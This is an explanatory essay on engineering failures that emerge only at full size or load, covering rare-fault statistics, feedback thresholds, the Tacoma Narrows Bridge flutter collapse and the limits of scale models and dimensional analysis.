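# Failures that appear only at full scale or full load

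## How a failure can depend on size

Some designs pass every small trial but fail when they are built at full size, fully loaded or used by everyone at once. A scale-dependent failure like this depends on a system's size, load or share of use as well as its design. The best-known cases are bridges. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a steady wind in November 1940, four months after it opened. The London Millennium Bridge swayed so violently under its first crowd in June 2000 that it stayed closed for over 18 months. Danielsson and Shin (2002) note in *Endogenous Risk* that the bridge could easily carry the crowd's weight. In software, a program that runs well on ten machines can crash on two thousand. In economic policy, a training scheme that helps its first hundred members find jobs may do much less for a whole city. These failures can happen without any change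 to the design after the successful trial, so the explanation has to lie in what the larger scale adds.

Engineers can try a design in several ways before they commit to it. A scale model is a smaller copy of the object, while a prototype is a working version at or near the intended size. NASA's technology readiness levels distinguish the two. As the National Academies describe them, level 6 accepts a working model below full scale, while level 7 requires a prototype at or near the planned scale. A partial load is a fraction of the intended load on the finished object, such as ten people on a bridge meant for two thousand. A staged rollout releases a product to a growing share of users or places, with a check at each stage. One form is canarying, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. Each method keeps something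 small and can miss a failure that depends on that thing.

Testers therefore need to define "size" exactly before they can test for it. In *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues (2026) collected 444 software faults that stay hidden at small scale and appear once some quantity passes a threshold. They sorted the faults by the quantity that had to grow: the amount of stored data in 176 cases, the load of requests and jobs in 154, the number of machines in 98 and the number of simultaneous breakdowns in 16. A test on a full-sized cluster with little data and few requests could have triggered fewer than a quarter of these faults.

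Size can matter in five ways:

- The physics changes with dimensions. A giant ten times as tall as a human, in an example of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that the University of Virginia's *Scaling* retells, would put 1,000 times the weight on thighbones with 100 times the cross-section, and break them at the first step.
- Rare faults meet many uses. A household seldom sees a new light bulb fail on its first day, and a hotel chain sees it regularly.
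- Users or parts interact. A few conversations leave a room quiet, but past a certain number of guests everybody is shouting.
- A shared resource runs out. The first shower of the morning is hot and the tenth is cold.
- The surroundings respond. One family selling its house gets the going price, while a whole street selling in the same week pushes the price down.

Exposure failures happen when something is used so many times that a rare fault shows up. Interaction failures happen when people affect one another or something they share, as in the loud party, the cold shower and the falling house price. Failures caused by changed physics can happen without any users.

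### Rare faults and many uses

Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring at each use, independently of other uses. If p is the chance per use, the chance of n uses without a fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test of 1,000 uses therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, of revealing the fault. In 10 million uses, the expected number of faults is 100, and the chance of seeing none is negligible. Hamilton (2012), an engineer at Amazon, wrote on a slide, "At scale the incredibly rare is commonplace." The same arithmetic applies to a harmful output that a language model produces once in many thousands of queries.

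Testers who see no failures can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, using what statisticians call the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. This limit is the failure rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failure, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

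In the example above, 1,000 clean trials put the upper limit on the fault rate at 3 in 1,000. That is 300 times the true rate, and it would allow 30,000 faults in 10 million uses. Lowering the limit to the true rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials.

The number of trials can be hard to count when the fault is a defect in a computer chip. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres passed their makers' tests and yet corrupt data silently, meaning that a program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. At that rate, a laboratory with ten chips has a 1% chance of owning a bad one, and a data centre with 100,000 chips should expect about 100. A bad chip errs repeatedly, but a million computations on one sound chip count as only one trial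 of this fault, because that chip doesn't have the defect. Among known bad processors on two platforms, the median rate was one wrong output in about 1,200 hours of checking, while chip makers often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical. On one widely deployed server platform, a few days of testing before use caught 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found.

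### Why many small trials are not one large trial

Enough trials will expose a rare fault. They may never expose an interaction failure, however many there are, if each trial is small.

Testing a product with 200 separate groups of 10 people is as good as one trial with 2,000 people for finding a fault that has a fixed chance of occurring for each person, but far weaker for finding a fault that arises between people. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, since each person can pair with N − 1 others and multiplying N by N − 1 counts every pair twice. A group of 10 therefore contains 45 pairs, and 200 such groups contain 9,000. The same 2,000 people in a single group form 1,999,000 pairs, about 222 times as many. If the fault needs three people, the separate groups contain 24,000 possible trios, while the single group contains about 1.33 billion.

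These counts are upper limits on the opportunities to interact, because most people in a crowd of 2,000 never meet. They can also leave out important effects, because people who never meet may still act on the same floor, price or server. Repeating a trial with ten people does not reproduce the combined effect of 2,000, because the effects of separate trials do not add together.

A Japanese experiment measured such a change directly. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, put cars of a single model on a flat circular track, 314 metres around, inside a baseball stadium. They asked the drivers to drive safely at a target speed of 30 km/h and varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. With up to 25 cars, traffic flowed freely. With 28 or more, jams formed, although the track had no bottleneck. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster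 of stopped or nearly stopped cars drifted backwards at about 20 km/h. If a hundred sessions with 25 cars had all passed without a jam, the rule of three would have set a low upper limit on the chance of a jam, but only for 25 cars. The threshold also depended on the drivers. On the first day they were so cautious that their speeds did not fluctuate more as the track filled, and the team left most of those sessions out of its main analysis.

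The economists Danielsson and Shin explain the difference using probability. If a thousand people walk independently, the chance that they all step together is practically zero, because it is the product of many small probabilities. Once they all react to the same moving floor, their steps are no longer independent, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives the wrong answer, and the true probability may be close to one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about AI agents, whose interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

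### Damping, feedback and threshold

Three more cars changed the traffic from flowing to jammed. The simplest equation in which a small change has so large an effect is that of a vibrating object:

m x'' + c x' + k x = 0

Here x is the object's distance from its resting position, x' is its velocity and x'' is its acceleration. The first term, the mass m times the acceleration, represents inertia. The last term, the stiffness k times the distance, represents a force that pulls the object back towards rest, as a spring does. The middle term, c times the velocity, is the damping force. When c is positive, this force opposes the motion and turns its energy into heat, as the damper on a self-closing door does. The terms add up to zero because no outside force acts.

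The sign of c decides what happens next. The energy of the vibration is E = ½m x'² + ½k x², and its rate of change works out, with the help of the equation, as −c x'². Since x'² is never negative, a positive c drains energy and a negative c supplies it. The full solution, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Under, Over and Critical Damping* derives for positive c, is

x(t) = A e^(−ct/2m) cos(ωt − φ)

as long as c² is less than 4mk. A and φ depend on how the motion starts, and ω sets the pace of the swings. With c above zero the exponential factor shrinks and the vibration dies away. With c at zero it continues for ever at the same size. With c below zero it grows exponentially, and Cook, in *Negative damping*, treats this case with the same equation. If c/m is 0.1 per second, the swings halve every 14 seconds. If it is −0.1 they double every 14 seconds, and a tremor of one millimetre reaches about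 a metre in two minutes and twenty seconds, unless something slows the growth or breaks first.

An ordinary structure left to itself has positive damping. A negative value comes from feedback, in which the motion changes a force and that force acts back on the motion. Suppose that each of N users pushes the structure in the direction in which it is already moving, with a force g x'. Moved to the left-hand side, these pushes subtract from the structure's own damping, c₀:

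m x'' + (c₀ − N g) x' + k x = 0

The net damping reaches zero at the threshold N = c₀/g, and the margin is the difference between that threshold and the current N. At Tacoma Narrows, the corresponding variable was wind speed, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* puts its critical value at around 40 miles per hour.

Suppose c₀ = 100 and g = 0.5, in any consistent units, so that the threshold is 200 users. Ten people reduce the net damping to 95, and the structure feels as steady as it did when empty. Each of the 200 groups of ten, tested separately, would report the same. With 190 people, the net damping is 5, and a vibration still dies away, but twenty times more slowly than on the empty structure. With 210 people, the net damping is −5, and a vibration grows.

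A tester can detect the problem with only 10 people by measuring how quickly a vibration dies away. This measurement can show that the damping has dropped from 100 to 95, and the tester can then calculate how many people would reduce it to zero. The method requires a precise instrument and assumes that each extra person adds the same feedback as each of the first ten. A tester who only watches for shaking will see nothing wrong at 10 people and perhaps nothing at 190.

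Feedback can produce a threshold where nothing vibrates in this sense. Brooker (2023), in *On The Acoustics of Cocktail Parties*, goes through a model that William MacLean published in 1959, half in jest, of the number of guests at which a party turns loud:

N₀ = K (1 + (D² + d₀²) / (d₀² S²))

Guests stand in groups of K, with one person speaking in each group. The distance d₀ is the closest at which people normally talk, D is a distance calculated from the room's volume and sound absorption, and S² is the lowest ratio of speech to noise at which listeners can comfortably follow what is said. If K is 4, D is twice d₀ and S² is 1, the party turns loud at 24 guests. The formula does not include the power of the voices. A guest who speaks up becomes easier to hear but adds to the noise for every other group, whose speakers then raise their voices too.

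### Overload and slow harm

A rope rated for 1,000 kilograms that breaks under 1,500 has failed by plain overload, which involves no feedback or new behaviour. Because the rope's strength was known, adding up the weights beforehand would have predicted the break.

A system can fail when a growing load exhausts a shared resource. Zhu and colleagues describe an encryption component in Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, that opened a new network connection for every request and by default left each one idle for 10 seconds before closing it. The number of open connections was therefore roughly ten times the number of requests per second, or about 50 at five requests a second and 10,000 at a thousand. A machine that allows 4,000 connections would run into trouble at about 400 requests a second. This limit is easy to calculate, but only for somebody who knows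 that the connections stay open and that the machine restricts their number. Otherwise, people discover the fault when the number of requests rises sharply, as happened in Hadoop.

Failures that take time to develop are easy to mistake for failures that depend on size, because large deployments usually last longer than trials. A car left outdoors for ten years will rust, but watching a thousand new cars for a week would reveal nothing. Of the defective chips that Google sent back to their makers for analysis, 29% failed tests they had earlier passed. These chips had deteriorated in use, so testing a bigger batch on the first day would not have revealed them.

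When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients took part and for how long. A thousand patients followed for one year and a hundred followed for ten both add up to 1,000 patient-years, but they are equal evidence only if the risk stays the same from year to year. If a drug commonly causes harm after five years, the smaller trial would detect it, but the larger one would end too early.

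## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge and wind-driven flutter

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was the third longest suspension bridge in the world when it opened on 1 July 1940. On a suspension bridge, the deck, or roadway, hangs by steel ropes from two main cables that run over tall towers. At Tacoma the towers stood 2,800 feet apart, and the deck between them was 39 feet wide and 8 feet deep. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* gives the ratio of width to span as 1 to 72, then unprecedented, and the ratio of depth to span as 1 to 350.

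Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had proposed a much stiffer design, with trusses 25 feet deep along the deck, at a cost of $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a consultant from New York, replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep and cut the cost to $6.4 million. According to STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers, Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, in which a long span's own weight gives it the stiffness it needs under traffic and deep trusses add little. The girders had to resist the wind's sideways push. The design allowed for winds of 120 mph, but the bridge fell in a wind of about 42 mph.

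### Four months of waves and an hour of twisting

The deck was already moving in May 1940, while workmen were finishing it. Waves ran along it as its two edges rose and fell together, and some of the men chewed lemons to combat seasickness. Engineers fitted hydraulic buffers at the towers, which made no noticeable difference. They also tied the side spans down with cables and ran diagonal ties between the deck and the main cables at mid-span. According to WSDOT, the tie-downs calmed the side spans but had no effect on the centre span.

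The size of the deck's waves had no simple relation to wind speed. Observers recorded movements of 48 inches in winds of 3 to 4 mph, but at other times saw no movement in winds of up to 35 mph. In the autumn the bridge stayed steady through storms with winds above 50 mph.

On the morning of 7 November, Frederick Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor whom the state had hired to study the waves in the deck, was on the bridge filming them. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* gives the wind speed as 38 mph early in the morning and 42 mph by ten o'clock. The deck rose and fell 38 times a minute, through about 3 feet. Just after ten it slowed to 12 cycles a minute and began to twist, one half of the span tilting left while the other half tilted right. Within minutes the roadway was tilting up to 45 degrees each way. At 11:02 a 600-foot section dropped into the water, and by 11:10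 most of the rest of the central span had followed.

Farquharson timed the twisting with a stopwatch at 12 cycles a minute, or 0.2 per second. Many people remember it as faster. In *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) found that the familiar video copies show the twisting 50% too fast, because technicians assumed that film shot at 16 frames a second had been shot at 24.

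### How a steady wind makes a deck twist

Engineers call this kind of motion flutter, a vibration in a steady wind in which the structure's own movement creates the forces that drive it. *Aerodynamics of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Larsen, 2000) traced those forces to large vortices, spinning pockets of low pressure that form at the upwind edge of the deck and drift across it.

When the deck rotates so that its upwind edge rises, air separates from the top of the upwind girder and a vortex forms behind it, above the deck. The low pressure in the vortex pulls the rising edge further up, so the wind does work on the deck. The vortex then drifts downwind, and once it passes the centre line it pulls up the downwind half of the deck. If the rotation has reversed by then, that half is rising, and the pull again adds to the motion. If the vortex drifts too slowly, the deck reverses while the vortex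 is still over the upwind half, and the pull opposes the motion. When the upwind edge moves down, the same process occurs beneath the deck.

Everything therefore depends on how long the vortex takes to cross. As Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, set out the model, Larsen assumed that the vortex moves at about a quarter of the wind speed and pulls with a constant force. The work over a full cycle is then zero when the crossing takes exactly one period of the twisting. A slower vortex drains energy and a faster one supplies it. With U for the wind speed, f for the number of twists per second and B for the width of the deck, the crossing takes 4B/U seconds and the period is 1/f, so the critical speed is

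U = 4 f B

For a deck 12 metres wide that twists 0.2 times a second, this comes to 9.6 metres per second, or about 21 mph. The wind on 7 November blew at roughly twice that speed. At the higher speed, on Larsen's assumptions, a vortex crossed the deck in half a period and passed the centre line just as the deck reversed.

Other things being equal, a longer span has a lower twisting frequency f, which lowers the critical wind speed given by the formula. A cross-section that is safe on a short bridge can therefore be unsafe on a long one.

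The vibration equation from the previous section expresses the same threshold in terms of damping. MIT OpenCourseWare writes it for the angle of twist θ, here in slightly different letters:

θ'' + (c₀ − a(U)) θ' + ω² θ = 0

Here a(U) is the amount by which the wind reduces the structure's own damping, c₀. In a light wind a(U) is negative, so the wind steadies the bridge. As the wind rises, a(U) passes through zero and keeps growing, and flutter begins when it exceeds c₀. In WSDOT's account, the twist was small at 10:03 and gigantic by 10:07. If it grew exponentially from one degree to 45 in those four minutes, it would have doubled about every 44 seconds, or every nine swings.

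### Why resonance does not fit

For decades, physics textbooks attributed the bridge's collapse to resonance instead. In resonance, an outside force repeats at an object's natural frequency, so each push adds to the last, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. The New York Times gave this explanation two days after the collapse, and Olson and colleagues found it in David Halliday and Robert Resnick's widely used textbooks from the early 1960s.

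In the American Journal of Physics in 1991, Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan criticized textbooks that blamed resonance without making clear what in the wind supplied the necessary rhythm. Gusts are too irregular to push a bridge every five seconds for an hour. A better candidate is the Kármán vortex street, the regular trail of vortices that a steady wind sheds alternately from the upper and lower sides of an obstacle, even a motionless one. The vortices' frequency is S U/D, where U is the wind speed, D is the obstacle's height, and S, the Strouhal number, depends on its shape. For this deck, S is about 0.11. With girders 8 feet deep and a wind of 42 mph, or 61.6 feet per second, the frequency is 0.11 × 61.6 / 8, or about 0.85 per second, which the literature usually rounds to 1. The bridge was twisting at 0.2 per second, at least four times too slowly for the vortices to have pushed in time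 with it.

The two explanations also differ about what a stronger wind would do. A resonant force matches the structure's natural frequency only near one wind speed, so the motion should fade once the wind exceeds that speed. Under flutter, the motion grows faster as the wind strengthens. Wind-tunnel measurements from just after the collapse, as Green and Unruh report them, show the wind's contribution to damping changing from positive to negative at a critical speed, then growing more negative in proportion to the wind speed, with no peak. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, blamed the combination of an H-shaped cross-section, which readily sheds a vortex from its leading edge, and low stiffness against twisting.

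Resonance may still explain the up-and-down waves of the bridge's first four months. Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, simulated the air and the whole bridge together in three dimensions, starting with the deck at rest. Up-and-down waves appeared first, at a frequency close to that of the vortices shed by a motionless deck, and grew before levelling off. Twisting followed, at about 0.19 cycles per second, and did not level off. If this is right, resonance is a good explanation of the harmless waves, but textbooks were wrong to apply it to the twisting that destroyed the bridge.

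### What remains in dispute

Most engineers now accept that flutter made the twisting grow. They agree less about the details of the airflow, and least about why the twisting began when it did.

Larsen's model gives the right critical wind speed, but Green and Unruh found that it departs from the measured damping in stronger winds. They added a broad region of low pressure that spreads across the deck behind the upwind girder as the deck rotates, and their version matches the measurements over a wider range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their formula has four adjustable parameters, they set the balance between its two parts by inspecting their own simulations, and they estimate that the error in some simulated points is as high as 30 to 50%. Their one piece of direct evidence is a few frames of film that show dust from the breaking concrete caught in a large vortex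 moving across the deck.

Arioli and Gazzola (2015) argue in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* that the bridge's own structure, rather than the wind, turned the waves into twisting. They modelled the bridge without air or damping and found that vertical waves above a certain energy suddenly transfer that energy to twisting, because the cables do not pull back in proportion to how far they move. On this view, the wind only had to build up the waves. They make a fair point that flutter accounts describe how a small twist grows but do little to explain why a deck that had been waving for hours changed its motion so abruptly. Kenneth Arkin, the chairman of the bridge authority, was watching targets at mid-span through a surveyor's instrument when the motion changed, and they swung out of view almost at once.

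The amplitudes are a problem for this theory. Arioli and Gazzola find instability in waves of about 4 metres (13 feet), which they take to be the size of the waves that day. Farquharson measured a total movement of about 3 feet, and WSDOT gives wave heights of 2 to 5 feet. Green and Unruh also ask why other suspension bridges stay stable in stronger winds, since they all have cables that behave this way.

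Song and colleagues built Arioli and Gazzola's structural equations into their simulation, so they could test the two theories against each other. The twisting stopped growing when they removed the wind partway through, but it still grew when they left the wind on and prevented all vertical motion. In the full simulation, the twisting began to grow when the waves held about 0.85 megajoules of energy, roughly a hundredth of the 82 megajoules that the purely structural theory requires. Further runs put the critical wind speed between 8 and 9 metres per second, close to Larsen's figure. These results are strong evidence that wind can produce the twisting without the waves.

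The simulation does not explain the timing, however. When simulated time is converted into seconds, the deck changed from waving to twisting a little over a minute after the wind began. The real bridge had been waving since about six in the morning, in winds well above the critical speed, and had survived stronger winds earlier that autumn. Song and colleagues left out structural damping, which would have slowed the growth of the twisting, but something else may also have delayed it.

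The ties at mid-span are the best candidate for what started the twisting. A steel band clamped around each main cable held them, and the federal investigators of 1941 thought it reasonably certain that the band on the north cable slipped before anything else failed. According to WSDOT, the slip left the north cable in two segments of unequal length, and the imbalance passed to the thin girders, which twisted easily. This would explain why the twisting began suddenly after hours of delay. *Tacoma Narrows 50 years later*, by Irwin, Stoyanoff and colleagues, still describes the loss of the ties as speculation, and the order of events is uncertain. In STRUCTURE's account, the north tie broke after the twisting had begun, so the twisting would have caused the break, which then made the twisting worse.

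### What the small models showed

Farquharson had already seen a model twist under certain conditions. The state commissioned wind-tunnel studies from him in 1940, after the deck had begun to move, and he and his students built a 1:200 model of the whole bridge and a 1:20 model of a short length of deck. He later told reporters that he and his colleagues had said that if the real bridge ever moved like the model, "it would be the end of the bridge."

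Federal defence research took priority over the bridge, and Farquharson finished the studies only on 2 November, five days before the collapse. He blamed the solid girders and proposed either cutting holes in them to let the wind through or covering them with curved steel to guide it past. Eldridge chose the curved steel and was collecting prices for it on the morning of 7 November. He expected to install enough within ten days to steady the bridge in a south wind, and to finish both sides in 45 days.

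The streamlining covers might not have saved the bridge. The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate the failure, and they delivered their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), on 28 March 1941. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether streamlining would have reduced the vertical waves, and saw some signs that it would have made the twisting worse. They judged the materials and workmanship good and the bridge safe against every steady force that designers usually considered. They blamed the failure on the bridge's extraordinary flexibility and its small capacity to absorb the energy of a vibration.

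For the same inquiry, Louis Dunn made the most important measurement in the laboratory at Caltech. He mounted a model of a short section of deck in a wind tunnel so that it could twist, and measured how the damping changed with the wind. A section model needs only the right cross-section and the freedom to move in the right way, not towers or cables, and Dunn's was enough to show the damping turning negative. Song and colleagues note that the 1941 section tests gave a critical speed of 4 f B, which Larsen and several later teams also found, while a 1:234 model of the entire bridge gave no reasonable value.

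Scanlan and a student, John Tomko, turned such tests into a general method in 1971. They treated the twisting force of the wind on each length of deck as a sum of terms, one for each kind of motion. In its early form the sum was

M = ½ ρ U² B² (m₁ y' + m₂ θ' + m₃ θ)

where ρ is the density of air, y is the vertical position of the deck, and the m's are numbers found by experiment. The middle term acts as damping. When m₂ is positive, the wind pushes the deck in the direction in which it is already turning. In dimensionless form these numbers are called flutter derivatives, and they vary with the ratio of the deck's vibration frequency to the wind speed. An engineer measures them on a small section, adds up the forces along the full span for each way in which the bridge can vibrate, and solves for the wind speed at which a vibration would begin to grow. Scanlan cites two separate predictions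 for a 1:100 model of the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge in Japan that came well within 10% of its measured response.

The builders of the replacement bridge at Tacoma did not yet have this method. They tested 76 deck sections in the wind tunnel before they found one that stayed stable at the wind speeds and angles they had set. Its roadway had three rows of open gratings. The bridge opened in October 1950 and is still in use.

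### Why nobody tested for it sooner

A small test could therefore reveal the bridge's twisting in the wind, and did as soon as someone ran one. Moisseiff's calculations could not have revealed it, because deflection theory deals with loads that press on a bridge and has no term for a force that depends on the bridge's own motion. The investigators of 1941 noted more generally that standards of stiffness against steady forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones.

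Better theory was available from aircraft engineers, who by the later 1930s, Scanlan writes, had a firm mathematical account of flutter in thin wings. Bridge engineers could also have learned from earlier collapses. The Brighton Chain Pier in England collapsed in 1836 and the Wheeling Suspension Bridge in Virginia in 1854. Arioli and Gazzola attribute both collapses to twisting, and an observer named Reid sketched the one at Brighton. After the Niagara-Clifton Bridge fell in 1889, no major suspension bridge collapsed for fifty years. The designers of the 1930s blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University who reviewed the record four months after the Tacoma Narrows collapse, wrote that the difficulties were not new and "had simply been forgotten."

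Engineers forgot that wind had destroyed earlier bridges partly because those bridges were shorter and much lighter. According to the 1941 inquiry, nobody realised that the same forces could affect a structure as large as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Engineers expected a long span's weight to keep it safe. The Tacoma bridge was heavy compared with the Brighton pier, but it was also far more flexible than any other long span of its day.

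The bridge's four months of service were in effect a full-size test, but the results were misleading. The deck moved, but its vertical waves stopped growing by themselves and did no visible structural damage. The state's engineers told local newspapers that the bounce was normal. The bridge had also withstood storms with winds above 50 mph, stronger than any on 7 November, which seemed to show that it was safe. But if the slipped band did start the twisting, those storms had tested the bridge only while its mid-span ties were holding, so they did not show how it would behave in the same winds after the band slipped.

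Farquharson's regular observations recorded the wind speed and the size and shape of the vertical waves. Each way a bridge can vibrate has its own damping, so even a perfect record of the waves would not have shown how close the deck was to twisting. To find that out, someone would have had to set the finished bridge twisting slightly at several wind speeds and time how long the motion took to die away.

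## Scale models and the conditions they cannot reproduce

A scale model can have exactly the right shape and still behave differently from the real object, because making an object smaller weakens some of the forces on it far more than others. Wind-tunnel models of the Tacoma Narrows deck twisted much as the real deck did, but other models have misled engineers.

Galileo opened *Two New Sciences* (1638) with this problem. In the dialogue, which Fowler reprints in *Galileo on Scaling*, an old man at the Venice shipyard has explained that big ships need heavier supports than small ones at launch because a big ship can break under its own weight. He holds that "one cannot argue from the small to the large." Sagredo objects that a large circle has the same properties as a small one, so a large machine with the proportions of a small one should be just as strong. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo,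 answers with the example of a wooden rod that sticks out from a wall. At one length, the rod can just carry its own weight. Every larger rod of the same proportions breaks, and every smaller one can carry an extra load.

As with Haldane's giant, weight grows with the cube of the length while strength grows only with the square, a relation that engineers call the square-cube law. Take a steel bar 1 metre long and 1 centimetre deep, resting on a support at each end. Its own weight bends it, and the greatest stress in it is

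¾ ρ g L² / h

where ρ is the density of steel, g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length and h is the depth. This comes to about 5.8 megapascals, some 2% of the 250 megapascals at which ordinary structural steel begins to bend permanently. A bar 80 times as large in every direction has 512,000 times the weight but only 6,400 times the cross-section. The stress is 80 times as high, about 460 megapascals, so the bar would give way before anyone put a load on it. For this shape, Galileo's limiting length is about 43 metres.

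### Dimensional analysis

Dimensional analysis extends Galileo's reasoning about weight and strength to wind and vibration, which involve other quantities as well. A physical law that holds in metres must also hold in feet, so engineers can rewrite it in terms of dimensionless numbers, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel.

The physicist Edgar Buckingham set out the general rule in 1914, although there were earlier versions by A. Vaschy (1892) and D. Riabouchinsky (1911), according to MIT OpenCourseWare. Suppose n independent quantities determine a result, and the dimensions of k of them can be combined to give the dimensions of the rest. In mechanics k is usually three, for length, mass and time. The result, in dimensionless form, then depends on only n − k dimensionless numbers. Buckingham wrote these numbers as Π, so the rule is called the pi theorem.

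Sonin works through the example of a freshly dyed elastic ball that hits a wall and leaves a round imprint. Five quantities determine the diameter d of the imprint: the ball's diameter D, its speed V, its density ρ, its stiffness E, and Poisson's ratio, a pure number for how far a material bulges sideways when squeezed. Five minus three leaves two numbers, so

d/D depends only on E/(ρV²) and Poisson's ratio.

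Neither of these numbers depends on the ball's size. A test with a marble therefore shows how a ball as big as a house would behave, if both are made of the same material and hit the wall at the same speed. The imprint will be the same fraction of the ball's diameter in both cases.

That conclusion depends on the list of five quantities. Sonin leaves out gravity, which hardly affects a small, fast ball. But a ball as big as a house might sag noticeably under its own weight. Adding g to the list produces a third dimensionless number, V²/(gD), which, unlike the first two, depends on the ball's size. At the same speed, this number is much smaller for the big ball, so the marble no longer reliably predicts how the big ball will behave.

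A model satisfies similitude when it has the same shape as the full-size object and the same value for every dimensionless number that matters. Where only one number matters, a model can be very accurate. *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly, 2011) compares two measurements of friction in smooth pipes. One apparatus, at Princeton, weighed about 25 tons and used compressed air. The other, at the University of Oregon, weighed about an ounce and used liquid helium and several gases. Where their ranges overlapped, the results agreed to within about 2%.

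### Why a bridge model cannot match everything

A bridge in the wind is harder. For a deck of a given shape in a steady wind, the list includes the wind speed U, the deck's width B, its natural frequency f, its mass per metre, its damping ratio, the density and viscosity of the air, and gravity. These eight quantities form five dimensionless numbers. A model builder can match two of them, the damping ratio and the deck's mass relative to the air around it, by choosing suitable materials and dampers. The other three are:

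- The Reynolds number, UB/ν, is the ratio of inertial to viscous effects in the flow. Here ν is the kinematic viscosity, the viscosity of the air divided by its density. Some engineers use the deck's depth instead of its width.
- The Froude number, U/√(gB), compares inertia with gravity. It matters for a suspension bridge because the cables owe much of their stiffness to the weight they carry.
- The reduced velocity, U/(fB), is the number of deck widths that the wind travels during one vibration. Larsen's threshold for flutter at Tacoma Narrows, U = 4fB, is a reduced velocity of 4.

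In a 1:80 model, the width is divided by 80, but gravity and the viscosity of ordinary air stay the same. Matching the full-scale Froude number requires dividing the wind speed by √80, or about 8.9, which divides the Reynolds number by 80 × 8.9, or about 715. Matching the Reynolds number requires multiplying the wind speed by 80. The following figures compare these choices for a deck 24 metres wide that vibrates once every two seconds in a wind of 20 metres per second.

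| | Full-size deck | 1:80 model with the same Froude number | 1:80 model with the same Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 24 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Wind speed | 20 m/s | 2.2 m/s | 1,600 m/s |
| Vibrations per second | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3,200 |
| Reduced velocity | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Froude number | 1.3 | 1.3 | 930 |
| Reynolds number | 32 million | 45,000 | 32 million |

The reduced velocity is easy to match, because the builder can adjust the model's stiffness until it vibrates at the right rate. The Reynolds number is harder to match, because it would require a wind of 1,600 metres per second, more than four times the speed of sound. Bolster and colleagues note that engineers can usually ignore the compression of air only below about half the speed of sound, so the test would introduce compression effects that do not occur at the real bridge.

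### What engineers give up

A full wind tunnel model of a bridge includes the towers and cables, so it normally has to have the same Froude number as the real bridge. It also has to fit in the tunnel. *Sectional versus full model wind tunnel testing* gives the example of a 915-metre bridge, which would need a scale of about 1:400 to fit in a tunnel 2.44 metres wide. At that scale, a 1.2-metre railing would be 3 millimetres high.

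A section model hangs on springs, which supply the stiffness that weight supplies on the real bridge, so the engineer doesn't have to match the Froude number and can run a faster wind. The model can also be larger. *Full-Scale/Model Test Comparisons to Validate the Traditional Atmospheric Boundary Layer Wind Tunnel* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives typical scales of 1:50 to 1:100 for section models and 1:100 to 1:300 for full models that move in the wind. Even so, the Reynolds number is usually tens or hundreds of times too low.

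Engineers usually justify this loss by pointing to the deck's sharp edges. On a smooth, round cylinder, the place where the air separates from the surface moves as the Reynolds number changes. Air cannot follow a sharp corner, so on a sharp-edged deck it should separate there at any Reynolds number. *Reynolds Number Effects in the Flow Around a Bluff Bridge Deck* (Schewe and Larsen, 1998) explains that if this assumption holds, engineers can measure drag, lift and the Strouhal number in a slow wind tunnel and apply them directly to the real structure.

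After leaving the surface at the corner, the air may return to it further along the deck. Where it returns, however, can depend on how soon the smooth flow becomes turbulent, which in turn depends on the Reynolds number.

### The approach spans of the Great Belt East Bridge

The assumption failed on the Great Belt East Bridge in Denmark, three years before it opened to traffic. In May 1995, the approach spans, which lead up to the suspension bridge, shook violently in a wind of 18 metres per second (De Miranda, 2023). Tests on a 1:80 model had put the critical wind speed at 23 metres per second. The Reynolds number was about 10⁵ in the model and about 10⁷ at the site.

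These spans shook because vortices left the deck in time with its natural frequency, the kind of resonance that may explain the early waves at Tacoma Narrows. With S again for the Strouhal number and D for the depth of the deck, resonance occurs near

U = f D / S

and a higher Strouhal number means trouble in a lighter wind.

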